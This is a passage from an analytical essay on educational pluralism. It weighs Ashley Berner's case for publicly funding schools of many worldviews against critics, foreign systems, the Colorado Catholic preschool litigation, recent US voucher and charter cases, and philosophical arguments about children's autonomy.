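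The claim about the common good separates Berner from many voucher advocates. Friedman accepted a version of it but asked only for minimum standards. Berner follows Glenn, who thinks public policy should aim for no failing schools.

In *Why 'School Choice' is a Strange Term*, an excerpt from her 2024 book, Berner describes American public education as uniform delivery with "eclectic content." School districts run most schools, but what children read varies widely, sometimes from one classroom to the next. She proposes the reverse, in which churches, charities and districts would all run publicly funded schools, and their pupils would learn much of the same history, science and literature.

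A Catholic school and a Montessori school could then keep their own rituals, discipline and moral vocabulary while preparing pupils for the same exams. The Netherlands funds creationist schools, but their pupils must show on national exams that they understand evolutionary theory, though they don't have to believe it. In England, funded schools of every kind must teach about a range of religions and philosophies.

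Berner relies here on a distinction between exposure, in which pupils meet competing ideas and can discuss them together, and indoctrination, in which a school presents one set of claims and leaves out the rest. By this definition, a sheltered school indoctrinates, but a committed school in Ebels-Duggan's sense does not, because it teaches about many worldviews even though it recommends one. Berner would presumably fund committed schools and be wary of sheltered ones, though she admits her book treats schools that emphasize cultural isolation too briefly.

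In a letter published by American Compass, a conservative policy group, Berner compares her model with two rivals:

| | State control | Libertarian choice | Educational pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs funded schools | The state | Mostly private groups | The state and private groups |
| Where the money goes | District schools | Wherever families take it | Any school that meets the state's standards |
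| Who judges quality | Mainly the state | Mainly parents | The state |
| Who decides what pupils learn | Districts, schools and even single teachers | Parents and schools | Often the state, at least in part |

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that pluralism would give an American state more control over lessons than it usually has over its own public schools. Berner hopes her system would be an "escape valve" for conflicts over values, and it probably would be for conflicts over a school's ethos. But someone would still have to choose the common content. Parents who now fight a school board over storybooks might fight a state curriculum office instead, and if they lost, they could not avoid the content by changing schools.

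### Kuyper and the authority of families

Glenn (2018), in *Democratic Pluralism in Education*, traces the idea that education belongs to civil society to Abraham Kuyper, a Dutch Calvinist theologian and statesman. In his account, Dutch Liberals who saw religious schooling as a source of superstition came to power in the 1870s. Their 1878 law committed the state to pay 30 percent of the cost of local public schools. It also set requirements that made every school more expensive to run, including religious schools that received no state funding. Kuyper remarked that religious schools would still be free, but free "to hurry on crutches" after a train pulled by the state's golden locomotive.

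In five days, opponents collected about 305,000 signatures from Protestants and 164,000 from Catholics asking the king not to sign the law. The petition failed, but the campaign left behind a national organization. Many religious people in the countryside and small towns then gained the vote, and by 1888 the Protestant and Catholic parties had a majority in parliament. Further bargaining led to a settlement in 1917 known as the Pacification. Dutch schools of many worldviews now receive equal public funding.

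Kuyper's principle of sphere sovereignty was that God alone has authority over everything and gives each institution, such as the family, the church or the state, limited authority over its own affairs. So parents' authority over their children's education does not come from the state, and the state may not take it over. Galston reaches much the same conclusion in his political pluralism without appealing to God, which may be why Berner calls him her favorite contemporary theorist.

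Like Galston's principle of accommodation, sphere sovereignty gives the state a reason not to take over schools but no reason to fund schools run by others. Kuyper's image of the crutches partly supplies one, since it suggests that a state that subsidizes one kind of school handicaps the others. This is a version of the complaint the Osmans might make about their tuition, and it depends on the same choice of baseline.

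American writers in this tradition speak of "principled pluralism," a term the Center for Public Justice, a Christian organization, uses for the view that the state is one responsible institution among many and must treat religion equally in public as well as private life. In the Center's *Reconsidering school choice and the benefits of principled pluralism*, the Lutheran pastor Thomas Johnston concludes that more states should adopt vouchers and praises Arizona's education savings accounts, which give families state money to spend on private schooling. But he worries that choice could bring back segregation, because many private schools grew up as havens for white families fleeing integration.

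Berner bases her academic conditions on the claim that education is a common good. Kuyper's principle of treating worldviews equally would not by itself require them, since a state could treat Catholics, Muslims and atheists equally by giving each family a check and never asking what the children learned.

### Tests, inspectors and checks without conditions

Berner criticizes programs that pay for private schooling and require little in return. She thinks pure markets often leave behind families in which nobody has been to college, and that parents can become deeply attached to schools that serve their children badly. She counted 52 voucher, tax-credit and savings-account programs in American states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico by 2018. Only 53 percent required pupils to take standardized tests, and 36 percent required that the results be published.

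She contrasts three states as they stood in 2019:

- *Indiana* required all private schools to give the state exam and publish the scores. Schools in its voucher program also received a letter grade, and a poor one could cost them new voucher pupils or their place in the program.
- *Florida* required only the scholarship pupils to take a test, and it could be a national one, but the state audited schools' finances more strictly than any other.
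- *Arizona* had three tax-credit programs, and none of them required any academic testing or reporting.

Berner considers Indiana and Florida much closer to the pluralist ideal. Johnston's favorable example also came from Arizona, though he was discussing its savings accounts, not its tax credits. Self-described pluralists can evidently disagree about whether a funded school must show the public that its pupils are learning.

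Test scores miss much of what a school does, so Berner also favors inspection. England's inspectors consider 27 indicators, including leadership and teaching. The closest American practice is charter renewal. In New York State, officials visit a charter school for two days, observe classes, examine the accounts, and question parents and staff. Their report helps determine whether the school may stay open. Inspection is expensive, so Berner suggests visiting consistently good schools less often.

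Common content is the hardest part of the model to bring to the United States, where Berner concedes that a compulsory common curriculum is unlikely. She proposes measures such as making schools post their curricula online, paying for independent reviews of textbooks, and teaching principals to recognize good materials. These might help, but they are much weaker than a Dutch national exam. Legislatures can fund diverse schools without requiring common content, and many of the programs she counted were roughly like this. Someone persuaded by her argument because of its conditions therefore has little reason to support a voucher law that lacks them.

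### Westheimer's objections

Joel Westheimer, an education professor at the University of Ottawa, reviewed Berner's paper for the National Education Policy Center three months after it appeared and called it more an advocacy brief than research (Westheimer, 2019). Berner's later writing answers some of his objections, at least in substance.

Westheimer objects most strongly to Berner's foreign comparisons. She cites countries that fund private schools and do well academically, but he replies that her evidence doesn't show that the funding caused the results. The studies behind the claim also leave out countries that fund private schools and score below the United States. He adds that nearly all her model countries are more equal than the United States. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 for equal incomes to 100 for complete inequality, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands score 25 and the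 United States scores 47. Parents in those countries also tend to have shorter working weeks, paid leave and public health care, so they have more time to compare schools.

In her 2024 excerpt, Berner acknowledges "real risks particular to the United States" and says that policy details matter enormously, but she does not explain there how the model would work amid American inequality. She had already addressed part of the problem in the paper Westheimer was reviewing, which discusses bus routes, advice for parents, and research showing that less educated parents find choice harder to navigate. She reports that in Baltimore, where high school pupils must choose a school, the trip to school by public transport typically takes half an hour or more.

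Westheimer also complains that private schools in Berner's model countries obey many government rules that American private schools do not. This is a good objection to copying the funding alone. But Berner wants the United States to copy the rules too, so he nearly agrees with her on this point.

He finds no evidence for Berner's claim that American public education is a "unitary" system, and points to the great variety of teaching methods in public schools. Berner later described the system as uniform in delivery and eclectic in content, which lets her agree that lessons vary while insisting that one kind of body runs the schools. But if public schools already differ a good deal, it is harder to say that they impose a single outlook on everyone. She would have to argue that the existing variety doesn't help families, because it follows teachers' habits and district boundaries instead of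 parents' convictions.

Westheimer doubts that private operators would make schooling more diverse, citing research on charter school chains that copy one model. Berner herself calls expanding successful chains "a smart bet," since a Stanford analysis found that they generally outperform locally run charters. She can want both proven models to spread and schools to differ, but funded schools may grow more alike if the state rewards high scores.

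Berner cites good studies showing that better textbooks raise achievement, but Westheimer correctly objects that none of them shows that private schools have better textbooks. Berner's own example of Massachusetts supports him, because she credits the state's success to a 1993 law that strengthened curricula, exams and teacher certification, none of which depends on who runs a school. Berner could reply that she never offered these studies as evidence for private schools. She says curriculum matters in every kind of school, and her 2024 book devotes a chapter to why structure and content belong together. Even so, a state could improve its curriculum and keep its common schools.

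Westheimer thinks she chose her evidence selectively, relying on Christian and libertarian think tanks whose reports were not peer-reviewed. She later wrote a paper for Cardus, one of the organizations he named, which will not ease that concern. He also says she ignored the political scientist David Campbell's finding that pupils at non-Catholic religious schools are less politically tolerant, but she did report it, as "slightly diminished" tolerance among graduates of Protestant schools.

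He also fears for the pupils who stay behind. He cites research on California by Gordon Lafer, who found that charter schools cost the Oakland school district a net $57.3 million in 2016–17, and that some charters screened out the children who were most expensive to teach. Berner's remedy is a "grand bargain" in which lawmakers raise funding for district schools and private options together. Her example was a 2017 Illinois law that did both, but she notes in the Cardus paper that Democratic legislators there had since defunded school choice.

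Finally, Westheimer sees an irony in using words like "pluralism" and "mosaic" to defend schools that admit only certain kinds of family. Berner would reply that common content brings other views into every classroom. But learning about other people is different from learning alongside them, and common content doesn't help a child the school has turned away.

### Whom may a funded school turn away?

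Berner says the government should never fund schools that promote sedition or discriminate by race, and *Norwood* supports her on race. She left open whether a state should fund a school that discriminates by sexual orientation, saying only that the question deserves serious deliberation. Her other remarks are mixed. The 2019 paper advises states that want more good private schools to let those schools choose families who agree with their mission, while the letter for American Compass notes that plural systems often regulate admissions and hiring. In 2024 she admitted that her book's discussion of religious schools and LGBTQ pupils and staff was "all too brief."

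Her allies disagree on the matter. Glenn thinks legal rules that protect staff behavior contrary to a religious school's teaching fundamentally challenge its mission. Johnston thinks education systems should not promote discrimination "of any form," and that schools can avoid it and still be true to themselves. The Denver archdiocese denies that its parish preschools can do both under Colorado's rules.

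Colorado's voters approved funding for universal preschool in 2020. Since 2022 the state has offered every child 15 free hours a week at a public or private preschool, including religious ones. Parents rank the preschools they want, and an algorithm matches children with places. The condition at issue in the Tenth Circuit's *St. Mary Catholic Parish in Littleton v. Roy* (2025) is that funded preschools must give every child an equal chance of enrolling, regardless of the child's or family's sexual orientation, gender identity, race, ethnicity, religion, disability, income or homelessness.

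The archdiocese told the 36 Catholic preschools it oversees not to join, although it let several preschools affiliated with Catholic Charities, which serve low-income families, take part. Two parishes and two parents joined the archdiocese in suing the state. The parish preschools say Catholic teaching requires them to consider the sexual orientation and gender identity of pupils and parents before admitting a child. They do not automatically refuse the children of same-sex couples, but one has turned away an elementary school pupil for this reason. Parents must also sign a statement accepting Catholic teaching on marriage and sexual identity.

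### What the two sides argued

The legal dispute depends on how *Employment Division v. Smith*, a 1990 case about the religious use of peyote, applies to Colorado's rule. Under *Smith*, a law usually doesn't have to make exceptions for believers if it is neutral toward religion and applies to everyone. If Colorado's rule meets both conditions, the state wins easily. Otherwise, the state must pass the much harder test that Montgomery County failed in *Mahmoud*.

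The preschools, with the Trump administration's support, argue that the rule does not really apply to everyone. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners* (2026) points out that Colorado lets preschools reserve places for disabled or low-income children, although the rule lists disability and income alongside sexual orientation. Preschools can also ask officials to approve other preferences. The state has approved 17, including one for children of teenage parents and one for children with dual-language needs who agree to eat a vegetarian diet. The program's director testified that officials might approve a preference for "gender-nonconforming children." The department also argues, more broadly, that *Smith* should not govern such cases, because Colorado is making people give up lawful religious practice to get a public benefit.

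Colorado answers that every approved preference must still comply with the nondiscrimination rule. The state's lawyer, Helen Norton, told the justices that religious preschools may join on the same terms as everyone else and can still teach their beliefs about sex, gender and marriage. According to The New Republic, the state wants both Catholic and same-sex parents to know that no publicly funded preschool will turn their child away because of who they are. PFPS's *Amicus Brief St Mary v Roy* (2026), filed on Colorado's side, also argues that funding preschools that exclude some children would defeat the purpose of a universal program.

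A federal trial judge ruled for Colorado in June 2024, and a three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit unanimously affirmed on September 30, 2025. The panel called the program a "model example" of neutral rules that still try to accommodate religion, according to The New York Sun's *Court Orders Colorado Catholic Preschools That Want State Funds To Admit Children*. The judges distinguished Maine's program in *Carson*, which had excluded schools because they were religious, from Colorado's, which lets preschools use public money for religious teaching. They also thought that the obstacles facing poor or disabled children differ completely from those facing children in LGBTQ families, so help for poor or disabled children did not show that the state could make an exception for the Catholic preschools.

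This reasoning is persuasive if the purpose of the rule is to widen access, because reserving a place for a disabled child widens access and refusing the son of two women narrows it. But a preschool that takes only poor children turns others away because of their family's income, which the text of the rule seems to forbid. The state's position was also weaker because Colorado had once let religious preschools favor members of their own congregation, though it has since repealed that preference.

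The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026 to hear the case, according to the law blog Religion Clause (2026). It limited its review to what counts as a generally applicable law and how far *Carson* reaches, and it declined to reconsider *Smith*, according to the National Constitution Center's *Public funding for religious preschools to face First Amendment test*. The justices heard argument on November 3. Several news reports judged that most of them seemed to favor the preschools, but as of November the Court had not ruled.

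Much of the argument concerned whether exclusion harms anyone when families have other options. The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026) quotes the archdiocese's lawyer, Nicholas Reaves, saying that funding Catholic preschools would not remove any places from the more than 2,000 preschools already taking part. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked why the state had provoked a clash when everybody could find a good school that suited them. Norton replied that preschools are not interchangeable, because parents need one that fits their lives.

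Norton's reply is strongest where there are few preschools. A couple in Denver can probably find another one nearby, but a couple in a small mountain town may have nowhere else to go. Neither Reaves's point about places nor Kavanaugh's question accounts for the insult of being rejected. But the preschools say their enrollment has fallen by 20 percent since the program began. One would expect this when the state makes their competitors free, and it fits Kuyper's image of the crutches well.

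### Strict conditions and loose ones

Strict conditions on public funding can remove the differences that made the schools worth funding separately. Berner's example is Quebec, which funds religious schools and had long let them adapt the provincial curriculum. In 2008 the province required all of them to teach a course on ethics and religion from a neutral standpoint, with no alternative versions. Loyola, a Catholic high school, objected, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in its favor in 2015. In Ebels-Duggan's terms, the province was making committed schools act like neutral ones for part of the day. Berner thinks such interference is rare in plural systems.

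If the conditions on funding are loose, the public pays for exclusion, including taxpayers whose own children the schools could refuse. Pluralists justify funding those preschools by arguing that education is a common good, so they can't dismiss the exclusion as a private matter between a church and its members.

Rules about content are easier for most schools to accept than rules about admission. A creationist school can teach evolution for the exam and then explain why it disagrees, so the requirement adds to its teaching without removing anything. Indonesia has similarly required its funded Islamic schools to follow most of the national curriculum, leaving the rest of the timetable for religious studies. But a school that regards a community of like-minded families as part of a religious education cannot keep that community under an open admissions rule.

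Colorado's policy tries to control whom a preschool admits but not what it teaches about religion. Schimke reports that families can still choose among dozens of religious preschools. The Catholic Charities preschools take part, which shows that Catholic teaching doesn't always rule out joining the program. But the archdiocese explains that they belong to a separate ministry with a different theological purpose, so their participation does not prove that the parish preschools could join without compromising their mission.

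As a compromise, a state might let schools select families for their commitments but not for their identity. A preschool could then ask every parent to support its teaching, but could not ask about anyone's sexual orientation. This would change little for a same-sex couple. Two married men cannot honestly accept a statement that marriage is only between a man and a woman, so a rule about commitments would exclude them just as a rule about identity would. The compromise would mainly help when parents' lives fit the school's teaching and only their opinions differ.

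The state can't avoid taking sides by choosing its conditions carefully, either. If no school can be neutral about how to live, it's hard to see how a rule about which schools deserve funding could be. Colorado's rule rejects the archdiocese's view of how a Catholic school should choose its families, and an exemption would treat equal access for gay families as less important than equal access for Black families. Pluralists already accept the rule against racial discrimination, so they need a reason for stopping there. Berner's reason in 2019 was mostly that federal law forbade racial discrimination and had not settled the rest.

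The Supreme Court may soon settle more of this question. If the justices find only that Colorado made too many exceptions, the state could try to keep its rule by ending them, though poor and disabled children might then lose their reserved places. A broader ruling could hold that any condition on public money must pass the harder test when it conflicts with a school's religious practice. That would put other parts of Berner's bargain at risk, perhaps including hiring rules and some content requirements. States could then struggle to fund religious schools on the terms she recommends, and a legislature that cared strongly about those terms might fund only its own schools.

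## Is public funding of many kinds of school the democratic norm?

In her 2019 paper, Berner calls educational pluralism "the democratic norm around the world" and the United States "an outlier." If she is right, a legislature that funded only its own schools would be out of step with most democracies. The claim is important to her case because Americans tend to treat the neighborhood public school as the default and expect people to justify every alternative, a habit that would look like a local custom if most democracies do something else.

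Her claim could mean several things, some much stronger than others:

- *Some funding:* most democracies pay for at least some schools that the government does not run.
- *Religious funding:* most of them pay for religious schools as well as secular ones.
- *Equal funding:* most of them pay for schools of every worldview on the same terms.

Evidence for some funding is not evidence for equal funding, though an argument about treating all worldviews fairly needs equal funding.

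### How many democracies, and how many pupils?

Berner illustrates the claim with more than a dozen places, but three of them aren't democratic countries. Hong Kong is not a democracy, and by most accounts neither is Singapore, although Berner counts it as one in her essay for Education Next. Hyderabad is an Indian city that was experimenting with vouchers for poor children. The others are Belgium, Denmark, France, Indonesia, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Australia and much of Canada. These examples show that some funding is ordinary among democracies. Whether a majority of all democracies provide it depends on how much support counts as funding. Denmark, on Berner's figures, pays 85 percent of the operating costs of nonpublic schools, while Mississippi in the 1970s only lent textbooks to pupils at such schools.

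However, most pupils in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, attend public schools. The OECD counts a school as private if a church, business or other nongovernmental body controls it and public agencies do not choose most of its board. It calls a private school "government-dependent" if the state provides at least half its core funding or pays its teachers, and "independent" otherwise. Its policy brief *How do public and private schools differ in OECD countries?* reports that the two kinds together teach about one pupil in five, from preschool to the end of secondary school. That share has barely changed since 2015. The share in publicly funded private schools must be smaller, since the total includes pupils whose parents pay the full fees.

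About four in five pupils across the OECD attend publicly run schools. Public funding of other schools may be the norm, but most pupils attend them in only a few countries.

### Six countries compared

The Netherlands comes closest to equal funding. Berner reports that a third of Dutch pupils attend government-run schools, so about two-thirds attend other kinds. The state funds all of them on the same basis and holds them to national standards and exams. The system used to favor founders who belonged to a recognized religion or philosophy over those who only had a new teaching method. Glenn noted in 2012 that the Dutch education council wanted to end that privilege, and a later law did so. Founders now mainly have to show that enough parents are interested and that the school is likely to be good.

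*England* paid for church schools before it had any state schools. Berner dates public funding to 1834 for religious schools and 1870 for secular ones. About a third of England's state-funded schools now have a religious character, and nearly all of those are Christian. Church of England schools make up about a quarter of state primary schools, not the majority of elementary education that Berner claims. Funded religious schools must accept inspection and teach about other faiths, but many may give priority to children of their own faith when they have too many applicants. Private schools get no such funding, and since January 2025 the government has charged 20 percent sales tax on their fees.

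In Sweden, public money has followed each child to the school the family chooses since the early 1990s, even if the school is run for profit. Funded schools may not charge fees and must teach the national curriculum. Religious schools must make prayers voluntary and keep religious instruction out of ordinary lessons. The Mennonite parents in Alberta wanted faith in every subject, so they could not have had their school under these rules. In 2025 a government inquiry recommended tighter limits on owners' profits.

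*France* signs contracts with private schools under the Debré law of 1959. The state pays the teachers, and the schools must follow the national curriculum and admit children whatever their beliefs. About one pupil in six attends a contract school, nearly always a Catholic one. Muslim schools have found these contracts hard to get and to keep. In 2023 the authorities in Lille canceled the contract of Averroès, a Muslim high school, but a court annulled the cancellation in April 2025. That year the government promised many more inspections of contract schools, after former pupils described decades of abuse at Notre-Dame de Bétharram, a Catholic school.

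In *Australia*, nongovernment schools teach more than a third of pupils. They may charge fees on top of their public grants, and the federal grant shrinks as parents' incomes rise. They must teach an approved curriculum and give national tests. Berner writes that half of independent school pupils come from the poorest quarter of the population. That would be surprising in schools that charge fees, and the OECD finds that private schools in its member countries generally enroll more advantaged pupils than public ones, which it says is the main reason they score better on international tests. A national agreement that took effect in 2025 focuses on raising federal funding for government schools.

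*Canada* has no national policy. Berner admires Alberta, which in the 1990s combined more equal funding, a wider choice of schools and a demanding provincial curriculum. Alberta pays accredited independent schools about 70 percent of the basic grant for each pupil, and British Columbia pays 50 or 35 percent, depending on how much a school spends. Ontario funds Catholic schools fully and other religious schools not at all, while the Atlantic provinces give independent schools little or nothing. Berner says that "most" provinces are pluralist, but only five of the ten fund independent schools. Her claim is accurate only if Ontario's system also counts as pluralist, which is doubtful because Catholic schools are the only religious schools it funds.

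All six countries fund religious schools somewhere, but only the Netherlands comes close to equal funding. Sweden treats religions alike by keeping religion out of lessons. In France and England, schools of every faith can qualify for funding, but the money goes overwhelmingly to Christian schools. This is partly because there are more Christian families and many old church schools, so it doesn't prove unfair treatment. Still, the system Berner describes doesn't match what a Muslim family in Lille or a Hindu family in Toronto would find. Advocates also chose most of these examples, so a random sample of democracies would probably look less generous.

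### The American exception

The United States already provides some public funding for different kinds of school. Most states pay for charter schools, many have vouchers or something similar, and several programs cover religious schools. Unlike the Dutch or the English, Americans still treat these payments as departures from the normal system, and opponents can challenge them in court state by state. Since 2025, Congress and the courts have made the American position harder to describe.

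#### The federal tax credit

The largest change is the scholarship tax credit that Congress created in July 2025, which applies only in states that opt in. *Federal Scholarship Tax Credit* (2026), from the scholarship organization directory SGOlist, lists 32 states as participating, 15 as undecided or waiting for legislation, and 4 as not participating as of November 5, evidently counting the District of Columbia as a state. The remaining states have until January 1 to join for 2027. Those that join must submit a list of approved scholarship organizations by February 15, or no organization in the state qualifies.

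The program is not limited to poor families. The opponents' fact sheet *What You Need to Know About the Regulations* (2026) cites the Treasury's estimate that 96 percent of families in participating states will be eligible, because the income limit is three times the local median. The Treasury also estimates that the credit could cost $26 billion a year by 2030, which would require about 15 million taxpayers to give the full $1,700.

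The conditions are very different from the ones Berner wants. According to the fact sheet, a participating state cannot reserve the scholarships for public school pupils or put stricter operating rules on scholarship organizations than the federal law does. The opponents conclude that states will be unable to protect academic quality or civil rights. That may go too far, because the rule as they describe it applies to the organizations that hand out the money, and states presumably keep the general power to regulate private schools that *Pierce* left them. But a state apparently could not make something like the Dutch exams a condition of this money. The IRS's *Federal Scholarship Tax Credit* (2026), a notice of proposed rules for later years, schedules a public hearing for December 15.

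#### Ohio's vouchers

In Ohio, by contrast, a state appeals court declared the EdChoice voucher program unconstitutional on October 15, 2026. The program began in 2005 with vouchers for pupils assigned to failing public schools, and it is now open to everyone. Ohio's constitution requires the legislature to secure "a thorough and efficient system of common schools," and the court held that EdChoice instead created "one or more systems of uncommon schools."

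In *State of Ohio Files Supreme Court Appeal in Vouchers Hurt Ohio Lawsuit*, janresseger (2026), a blogger critical of vouchers, quotes the judges' three reasons for calling the funded schools uncommon. The schools, not the parents, decide which children to admit. They are concentrated in urban counties, so many families have none nearby. The state does not meaningfully supervise them.

None of these reasons is that the schools are private or religious. A legislature could answer the complaint about supervision by adopting Berner's tests and inspections. Admissions would be harder to fix, as the Colorado preschools have shown, and rural Ohio might never have enough pupils to fill several kinds of school. Even so, the ruling is easier to reconcile with well-regulated pluralism than it first appears.

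Ohio's attorney general, Andy Wilson, appealed to the state supreme court on November 30. He argues that the constitution does not forbid the state to pay for choices outside the public schools. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld an earlier Cleveland voucher program in 1999 under the same clause, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that program under the federal constitution in 2002. Wilson says more than 140,000 pupils rely on EdChoice, according to The Vindicator's *Ohio appeals ruling striking down school vouchers* (2026).

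The two sides also disagree about money. The blogger says that vouchers cost the public schools $1.2 billion a year, and that most recipients were already in private schools before the state paid. Wilson replies that the legislature sets the two budgets separately, so ending EdChoice would not guarantee public schools more money. He is right that there is no guarantee, but both payments come from the state's general fund, so a legislature with limited revenue still has to choose how much to spend on each.

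The vouchers continue for now because the appeals judges suspended their ruling while it is appealed, according to J News Network's *School Choice Ohio vows to fight on after appeals court upholds ruling* (2026). The state supreme court will have five Republicans and two Democrats from January, and the blogger reports that many people doubt it will side with the school districts that sued.

#### Oklahoma's Jewish charter school

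The Oklahoma case concerns a school that would be both public and religious. State law treats charter schools as public schools and requires them to be nonsectarian. On September 24, 2026, a federal judge, David Russell, temporarily barred the state from using the nonsectarian requirement to exclude the National Ben Gamla Jewish Charter School Foundation. Russell relied on *Carson*, reasoning that Oklahoma had created a generally available benefit, the chance to apply to run a charter school, and then excluded religious applicants (Raymond, 2026, *Oklahoma must allow taxpayer-funded religious charter school, judge rules*).

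But unlike the private schools in Maine's tuition program, a Jewish charter school would be a public school that taught a religion. That would be ordinary in England, but in American law it raises the separate question of whether the government is establishing a religion. In 2025 the Supreme Court split four to four in a similar case about a Catholic charter school, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett not taking part.

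The school has not opened despite Russell's order. The state charter board had turned the foundation down before the lawsuit, and then chose not to defend the rule in court, leaving that to a group of taxpayers and families. On October 12 the board narrowly rejected the school again (Wallis 2026, *Ben Gamla Jewish Charter School narrowly rejected*). Later that month it voted to appeal the order it had sought (Eger 2026, *Oklahoma charter board votes to appeal a court order it asked for*). It is odd for the winning side to appeal, and the most likely explanation is that the board wants a higher court to settle the matter. In mid-November the school was still only a proposal, and Wallis's *How a proposed Oklahoma Jewish charter school could end up in the Supreme Court* (2026) described one possible route for the case.

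These developments bring the United States closer to other democracies in the kinds of school it funds, but hardly closer in what it requires of those schools. Berner's word "outlier" described the country better in 2019 than it does now. It might be more accurate today to say that Americans are starting to fund religious schools widely without the exams and inspections that usually come with such funding elsewhere.

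### From common practice to good policy

If every democracy except the United States funded religious schools, that would show that such funding is compatible with democracy. Nineteenth-century Americans feared that public money for Catholic schools would undermine free government, but the Dutch have funded Catholic schools on equal terms for more than a century and still have free elections. The long American record likewise shows that democracy is compatible with funding only common schools, but neither record shows which policy is better.

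A common practice can also be wrong. In 1900 nearly every democracy denied women the vote in national elections, and a defender of that policy could have called it the democratic norm.

A more careful version of Berner's argument would treat each country's policy as a piece of evidence. If many countries had faced the same problem and independently chosen the same policy, that would be some reason to trust it, but most of them did not choose independently. Many inherited their schools from churches that were teaching children long before the state got involved. Australia, Canada and Hong Kong acquired many of theirs under British rule, so their policies are weaker evidence than three independent decisions would be.

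Glenn, who favors these systems, thinks the room Western states make for religious groups probably owes more to "historical developments and the balance of political forces" than to any theory. People then often justify the result by citing subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Some public support for religion began as compensation for church property that governments had confiscated or destroyed. That may have justified paying the Catholic Church, but it doesn't justify funding a Montessori school or a mosque school.

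Bargains like these favor the groups that were strong enough to negotiate them. Catholics and Protestants settled the terms in Ontario in 1867, and they dominated the Dutch settlement of 1917 along with liberals and socialists. There were hardly any Muslims in either place. Muslims could later use the Dutch bargain because it was written in general terms, but Ontario's named its beneficiaries. Glenn himself says that supporting one faith alone would violate equality, whatever the history behind it. He also quotes the French scholar Olivier Roy, who says that Western countries have fitted Islam into whatever place each had already given to religion. Public funding of diverse schools is common partly because it protects established churches, so its prevalence is poor evidence for a principle of fairness among worldviews.

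Berner uses history in a similar way against the American system. She calls it "historically contingent," meaning it could easily have turned out otherwise, and traces it to Protestant fear of Catholic immigrants. But the Dutch and Canadian systems are just as contingent, so if contingency counts against the common school, it counts against them too. She could reply that the American system came from prejudice, which is a worse origin than the compromise that produced the Dutch one. That is true, but people today can have good reasons for keeping an institution that others founded for bad ones. Many Americans who defend common schools now want them to include Catholics, which is nearly the opposite of what the nativists wanted.

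The compromises support Berner's case better than a count of countries does. Dutch Calvinists, Catholics, liberals and socialists accepted the same terms after decades of conflict, which showed that people with opposed views of life could live with this policy. A bargain falls a little short of what political liberals such as Ebels-Duggan want, because each side may accept it only as the best it can get and try to reopen it when it grows stronger. But the Dutch terms have lasted through large changes in who is religious and who holds power, which suggests that they are more than a truce. Still, this is an argument about one country's success, and it would be just as strong if no other country funded schools this way.

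Berner also wants Americans to ask whether uniformity "comports with democratic principles in the first place." Other countries' practices can't settle that question. She would have to show that funding only common schools wrongs somebody, which returns her to arguments about conscience and neutrality. Galston's pluralism gives her little help, because he concedes that decent constitutions can reasonably rank public values differently. On that view, one would expect free countries to organize their schools differently, and a country would not need to justify its system merely because most others had chosen another.

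In the dispute over the Osmans' tuition, foreign examples such as the Dutch and Albertan systems have a more modest use. Like early American funding of church schools, they show that the present arrangement is one of several workable choices, so a legislature has to defend it on its merits.

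## Do children's independence and shared citizenship count against these schools?

A legislature that decides not to fund religious schools needs a better reason than habit. Two possible reasons concern people the parents do not speak for. Pupils might grow up unable to judge their parents' way of life for themselves, and other citizens might have to share a country with adults who never learned to live with them. Both worries apply whoever pays for the school, so if they are serious enough, they count against permitting some private schools as well as against funding them.

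### Rights held in trust

The best-known name for the worry about pupils comes from a 1980 essay by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, "The Child's Right to an Open Future." He thought adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. A baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who cripples her takes away a freedom she would have had later. Feinberg thought an upbringing that prepares a child for only one way of life wrongs her similarly, because by the time she is an adult, other people have already made her most important choices.

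Taken literally, a child's right to an open future is impossible to respect, because every upbringing closes off some futures. A girl who practices the violin for four hours a day will probably never be a gymnast, but few people would say her parents have wronged her. Defenders of the right therefore have to say which futures must stay open, or how many.

Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, avoids this problem by asking what a child needs to find a life that is good for her. He starts from the claim that justice requires everyone to have a significant opportunity to live well. To live well, a person must have a good way of life and endorse it "from the inside." Some children are born into bad ways of life, and others into good ones that they will never be able to endorse, so they can live well only if they find something better. Brighouse thinks careful reasoning,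 though fallible, is the most reliable way to find it. Most children learn to reason this way only if somebody teaches them, and some parents won't, so he concludes that the state must make sure children get the chance to learn.

He gives the example of gay teenagers in the United States, who attempted suicide at several times the rate of their classmates. One possible explanation is that many had never seen anyone like themselves living a good life. If so, an education that showed them only their parents' world left them worse off through no choice of their own.

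Brighouse's proposal is fairly modest. Pupils would study the ordinary academic subjects and learn to spot bad arguments, how various religious and nonreligious thinkers reason, and how people have described converting or losing their faith. Teachers would not require pupils to apply these skills to their own beliefs, just as Latin teachers do not require anyone to speak Latin. Brighouse would also let committed believers address the class, because he thinks a child can't autonomously accept or reject a religion until she has heard someone advocate it with some enthusiasm.

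Pupils would not have to abandon the beliefs they grew up with. Brighouse imagines a woman whose socialism began with stories told by a grandmother she adored. Her belief becomes autonomous once she has weighed it against serious alternatives, even if she remains a socialist. This makes Brighouse's version harder for Galston to reject than a demand that everyone live like Socrates, since a boy could go through such a school and still become a monk.

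Adam Swift, a political philosopher at University College London, goes further in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*. He observes that nobody thinks he may raise someone else's child in his religion, and asks why he may raise his own child in it. He argues that children need a close relationship with particular adults who love them and can act spontaneously around them, and that parents have only as much authority as this relationship requires. Parents who share their lives with their children will influence the children's religious views anyway, but they exceed their authority if they deliberately try to shape those views, even if the children would still become autonomous. On this theory, parents have no right to choose a school in order to pass on their faith, even if the school teaches fairly about other faiths.

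Swift's distinction between sharing and shaping seems too fine to guide policy. A mother who takes her son to Mass because she wants his company and hopes he will come to believe is doing both. Swift also acknowledges that many religious parents, and some atheists, will reject his premises. Brighouse's argument is more useful to a legislature because it restricts parents much less.

### Paying for schools in order to supervise them

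Some philosophers who share Brighouse's concern for autonomy think the state should fund religious schools. Merry (2007), in *Should the State Fund Religious Schools?*, argues that the state should fund and oversee every school it allows to operate. He gives little weight to parents' consciences, because he cares more about the education children deserve than about what their parents prefer. He thinks a state neglects children when it lets them attend a school without checking on it.

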